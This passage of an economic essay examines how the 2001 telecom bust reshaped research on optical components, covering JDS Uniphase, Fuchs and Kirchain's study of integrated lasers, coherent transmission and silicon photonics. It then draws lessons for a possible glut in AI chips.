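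Researchers can separate the effect of production experience on costs from the effect of time when output changes for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American weapons production in the Second World War because the government ordered huge numbers of planes and ships regardless of cost. It attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and the rest to a time trend.

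If the same split held for AI chips, costs would fall about 20 percent in the first year of flat output, compared with 14 percent on the pure learning curve. After a 90 percent drop in output, they would fall about 15 percent instead of 2. Wartime factories are weak evidence for which figure is closer for AI chips. The 15 percent is probably too high, because cost reductions that come with time still depend on engineers' work, and AI buyers now pay for much of the engineering that makes HBM and large packages cheaper.

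## Optical components after the telecom bust of 2001

In 2001, telecom companies stopped ordering optical components and stayed away for years. These components are the lasers, modulators and detectors that send data through optical fibre, and the optical engines in today's AI switches descend from them. Their makers could not count on a quick recovery, unlike graphics card and memory makers, who kept up their research through past gluts partly because they expected customers back within a year or two.

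### The boom and the fall

In the 1990s, engineers learned to send many wavelengths of light through one fibre and amplify them all at once, just as the internet was opening to the public. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecom boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast.

The most damaging forecast was that internet traffic doubled about every three months. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* traces the figure to a 1996 report by the carrier WorldCom. It may have been true briefly in 1995 and 1996, but in early 1998 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko reported that AT&T's internet traffic had only doubled in 1997. Over three years, doubling every year multiplies traffic by 8, while doubling every three months multiplies it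 by 4,096.

Carriers borrowed heavily to lay fibre. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* puts construction from 1995 to 2000 at 80 to 90 million miles, presumably counting each strand in a cable separately, and cites an estimate that 95 percent of it was unused in 2001. At the peak of the boom, telecom lasers brought in more money than all other lasers combined, according to Laser Focus World's *Innovation ignores economics*.

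The table shows what happened to JDS Uniphase, the largest component maker, and to Nortel, a Canadian company that built complete optical systems. The figures are approximate.

| | Peak | After the fall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDS Uniphase, yearly sales | $3.2 billion (to June 2001) | $0.7 billion (to June 2003) | −79% |
| JDS Uniphase, research spending | $325 million | $155 million | −52% |
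| JDS Uniphase, staff | 29,000 | 6,000 | −79% |
| Nortel, yearly sales | $30 billion (2000) | $11 billion (2002) | −65% |
| Nortel, staff | 95,000 | 37,000 | −61% |

JDS Uniphase also wrote off nearly $50 billion, mostly because it had overpaid for other companies using its own shares when the stock market valued it at up to $181 billion. Its research cuts are a better measure of lost engineering than the write-off. The company halved its research budget in two years, even though research rose from about 10 to 23 percent of sales because sales fell faster.

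Outside investment also fell. The National Research Council's *Optics and Photonics* (2013) estimates that venture capitalists invested close to $8 billion in optical companies in telecom and networking in 2000 and less than $2 billion in 2010. Communications companies first funded in 1998 returned an average of 272 percent a year, while those first funded in 2000 and 2001 lost money on average.

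### Two ways to build a laser

The best evidence on how the bust affected innovation concerns the choice between discrete and integrated transmitters. A transmitter needs a laser to produce light and a modulator to encode data in it. In the older, discrete design, these are two separate parts assembled in a package. In the newer, integrated design, both are on one chip, which is smaller and takes less assembly. Integration was also a step towards chips with many optical parts, which researchers thought computers would eventually need.

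Component makers competed to be first with a better product until 2000, and on cost afterwards. They could cut costs by integrating parts or by moving to low-wage countries. Fuchs and Kirchain compared the two options in *Changing Paths* (2007). They worked with 23 companies, including component makers that together held over half the market, and conducted more than 100 interviews. They used the companies' factory data to build a model that adds up the cost of every manufacturing step, based on its yield, wages, materials and equipment. They published the final version of the study as *Design for Location?* in 2010.

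The costs below are for 30,000 units a year and follow from the savings they report.

| | Made in the United States | Made in developing East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete design | about $660 | about $465 |
| Integrated design | about $565 | about $380, if anyone could make it there |

In the United States, the integrated design cost $92 less per unit than the discrete one, even though only 2.3 percent of the chips worked. Companies could not yet make the integrated design in East Asia. Engineers sometimes went days without producing a working device, and designers had to visit the production line several times a day. Companies therefore had to choose between a US-made integrated part at $565 and an East Asian discrete part at $465. To match the cost of the discrete part, a US factory would have had to raise its yield from 2.3 to 3.3 percent, in a business where products lasted about three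 years.

A company could not hedge by doing both, because costs kept falling substantially until production reached around 30,000 units a year, which was the entire market for this product in 2001. Fuchs and Kirchain's *Design for Location*, a short version of the study, reports that seven of the eight component makers with US headquarters moved production abroad and made the older design there.

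The East Asian costs are partly guesswork. None of the companies that supplied data made these lasers there, so Fuchs and Kirchain used the differences they had seen between assembly plants, such as wages of $2.60 an hour instead of $15. But a second test supports the same conclusion. They assumed that a US company could add a third part, an isolator, to the chip at no cost. At 100,000 units a year, the discrete version from East Asia would still be cheaper if local suppliers cut the price of materials by 35 percent, a cut that two interviewees from different companies thought reasonable.

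The bust changed which research was profitable, as well as how much research companies could afford. Integrated lasers had been a good investment when customers paid for novelty, but they became a poor one after the bust, even though the technology had not gotten worse.

### Where the inventors went

In *Gains from others' losses*, Yang, Nugent and Fuchs (2016) used patents to check whether companies behaved as the cost model suggests. They followed the 28 leading US makers of optical components for telecom and the inventors named on their patents. Companies that moved production abroad patented less in integration and more in everything else. Most of their inventors left for companies outside the industry and stopped working on integration. An important minority of the integration inventors joined a single company that still manufactured in the United States and went on to dominate the field.

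That company was probably Infinera, which investors founded around the time of the crash. In 2004 it began selling systems that put dozens of optical parts on a pair of chips. The National Research Council lists Infinera, Kotura and Luxtera as start-ups that kept all their manufacturing in the country with help from venture capital or government grants. Fuchs (2017), in *Global Manufacturing and the Future of Technology*, reports that the companies that stayed were all private and backed by venture investors or the government, while publicly traded companies left.

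These results are correlations, and companies that moved abroad may already have been losing interest in integration. An earlier draft, which SSTI's *“Recoupling” Manufacturing and Innovation* summarizes, tried to account for this by controlling for revenue, research spending and the bust. Each additional year with both assembly and chip fabrication abroad was associated with 0.59 fewer integration patents. Moving assembly alone had no clear effect in that draft, which fits the interviews, since the designers needed to be near the fabrication line.

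*Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?* examines a separate case, Taiwanese companies that gained permission to move production somewhere cheaper. New product inventions fell sharply in the affected categories, while inventions in manufacturing methods did not change significantly. Offshoring can evidently reduce product invention without a crash, though in optics the crash made it urgent to move production somewhere cheaper.

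The National Research Council notes that patenting by US companies and institutions fell from 2001 to 2004, while Japanese patenting in the same field kept rising. US companies told Fuchs and Kirchain that Japanese rivals, with longer planning horizons and government research funding, might be well ahead in integration.

### Cheap capacity first, new technology later

Buyers of network capacity benefited almost immediately. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing $12 billion. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million. Without any engineering improvement, the new owners could charge far less than the old ones because they did not have to recover the network's original cost.

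This capacity took years to fill. If only 5 percent of the fibre was in use, traffic had to grow 20-fold to fill all of it. That takes a little over four years if traffic doubles each year, or nearly seven if it grows 55 percent a year, which is closer to the rate after 2002. In practice it took longer, because operators could also put more wavelengths on fibres already in use. The National Research Council credits the growth of the internet in the decade before 2013 to earlier generations of optical technology.

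New technology arrived more slowly, and different people paid for each part of it.

| Advance | Main early funders | First sales | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large integrated chips | venture investors | 2004 | late 2000s, mostly from one company |
| Coherent transmission | equipment makers | 2008 | early 2010s |
| Silicon photonics | venture investors, the US military, Intel | 2007 | from about 2016 |
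| Cheap 100 Gb/s modules | module makers, for cloud companies | about 2015 | from about 2017 |

Coherent transmission is the clearest example of a struggling company making technical progress. Older systems switched light on and off, and the receiver measured only its brightness. A coherent receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser to measure the wave's phase (its position in the cycle). With four possible phases on each of two polarizations (the directions in which light vibrates), every pulse carries four bits instead of one. A digital chip then removes the distortion that the fibre adds.

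Researchers had explored coherent transmission in the 1980s but mostly dropped it when optical amplifiers offered a simpler way to send signals over long distances. It became practical in the 2000s because ordinary silicon chips had become fast enough to correct the signal. Buyers of computers and phones had largely funded that improvement in chips. Nortel sold its first coherent systems in 2008, at 40 billion bits per second (Gb/s) on each wavelength, and Verizon put a 100 Gb/s version into service between Paris and Frankfurt at the end of 2009. Nortel was bankrupt by then, and its competitor Ciena bought its optical business.

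According to Hecht, Lucent promised 10 Gb/s per wavelength by the end of 1998. Counting from then, the next tenfold gain, to 100 Gb/s, took about 11 years, while the earlier increase from 2.5 to 10 Gb/s had taken only a few. The slowdown was partly technical, because faster pulses suffer much more distortion. But operators with spare fibre could also add capacity by lighting another strand with old equipment, which made faster equipment less valuable.

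Silicon photonics uses ordinary chip-making methods to produce optical parts. Luxtera started in 2001, Intel demonstrated a fast silicon modulator in 2004, and Luxtera was selling optical cables for computers by 2007. Sales stayed small until cloud companies began buying. Intel began volume shipments of 100 Gb/s modules for data centres in 2016.

The cloud companies also made modules cheaper by relaxing the requirements. Telecom equipment has to work for many years in places with poor cooling. Facebook's 2017 specification for a 100 Gb/s module required a reach of only 500 metres instead of two kilometres, and a temperature range of 15 to 55°C instead of 0 to 70°C, so more parts passed their tests.

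### How far the comparison carries to AI chips

Internet traffic kept growing by at least 50% a year throughout the bust, but JDS Uniphase still lost four-fifths of its sales. Growing use of AI would not necessarily protect chipmakers if customers had already bought more chips than they needed. A ban on using AI would be harsher than anything the optical industry went through, because use would fall.

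An AI chip glut should clear sooner than the fibre glut did, because fibre in the ground lasts for decades, whereas AI chips are usually worth running for perhaps six years. The glut could still last for most of those six years. If the stock of chips had been growing 2.5-fold a year when orders stopped, only 16 percent of the chips would be more than two years old, so only that share would have been retired after four years. The share would reach 40 percent after five years, and the remaining 60 percent would be retired in the sixth. Surplus chips would therefore compete with new designs for about as long as Nvidia took to get from the V100 to the H100, and replacement orders would then rise sharply.

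I think the number of suppliers matters more than the life of the product, and optics had the advantage of many suppliers. Venture capitalists had funded 200 to 300 component companies by 2000. Most of the big companies gave up on integration, but it survived because one start-up hired their inventors and a few others kept working on it. By contrast, only three companies make nearly all HBM, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips. If TSMC stopped work on its largest packages, its engineers would have few other places to use what they knew.

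However, today's suppliers are financially much stronger. Nvidia is highly profitable, and its largest customers have income from other businesses, unlike the indebted carriers of 2001. These companies could choose to fund research through a long slump, an option JDS Uniphase did not have.

The specific trap that Fuchs and Kirchain found may not recur. Fuchs calls optical components an "extremely constrained" case, in which the market was too small for two factories and research could not be separated from production. AI chips sell in the millions, and Nvidia already designs them in one country and has them made in another. But the preference for a cheap, proven part over a better one that is hard to make could return. After a collapse in AI demand, an accelerator with two ordinary dies and last year's memory might well beat a giant package on price, as the discrete laser beat the integrated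 one.

Investors kept funding integrated optics partly because they saw a bigger market ahead. Fuchs and Kirchain contrasted the thousands of units a year that telecom bought with the billions that computers might one day need. Data centres took more than a decade to place those orders.
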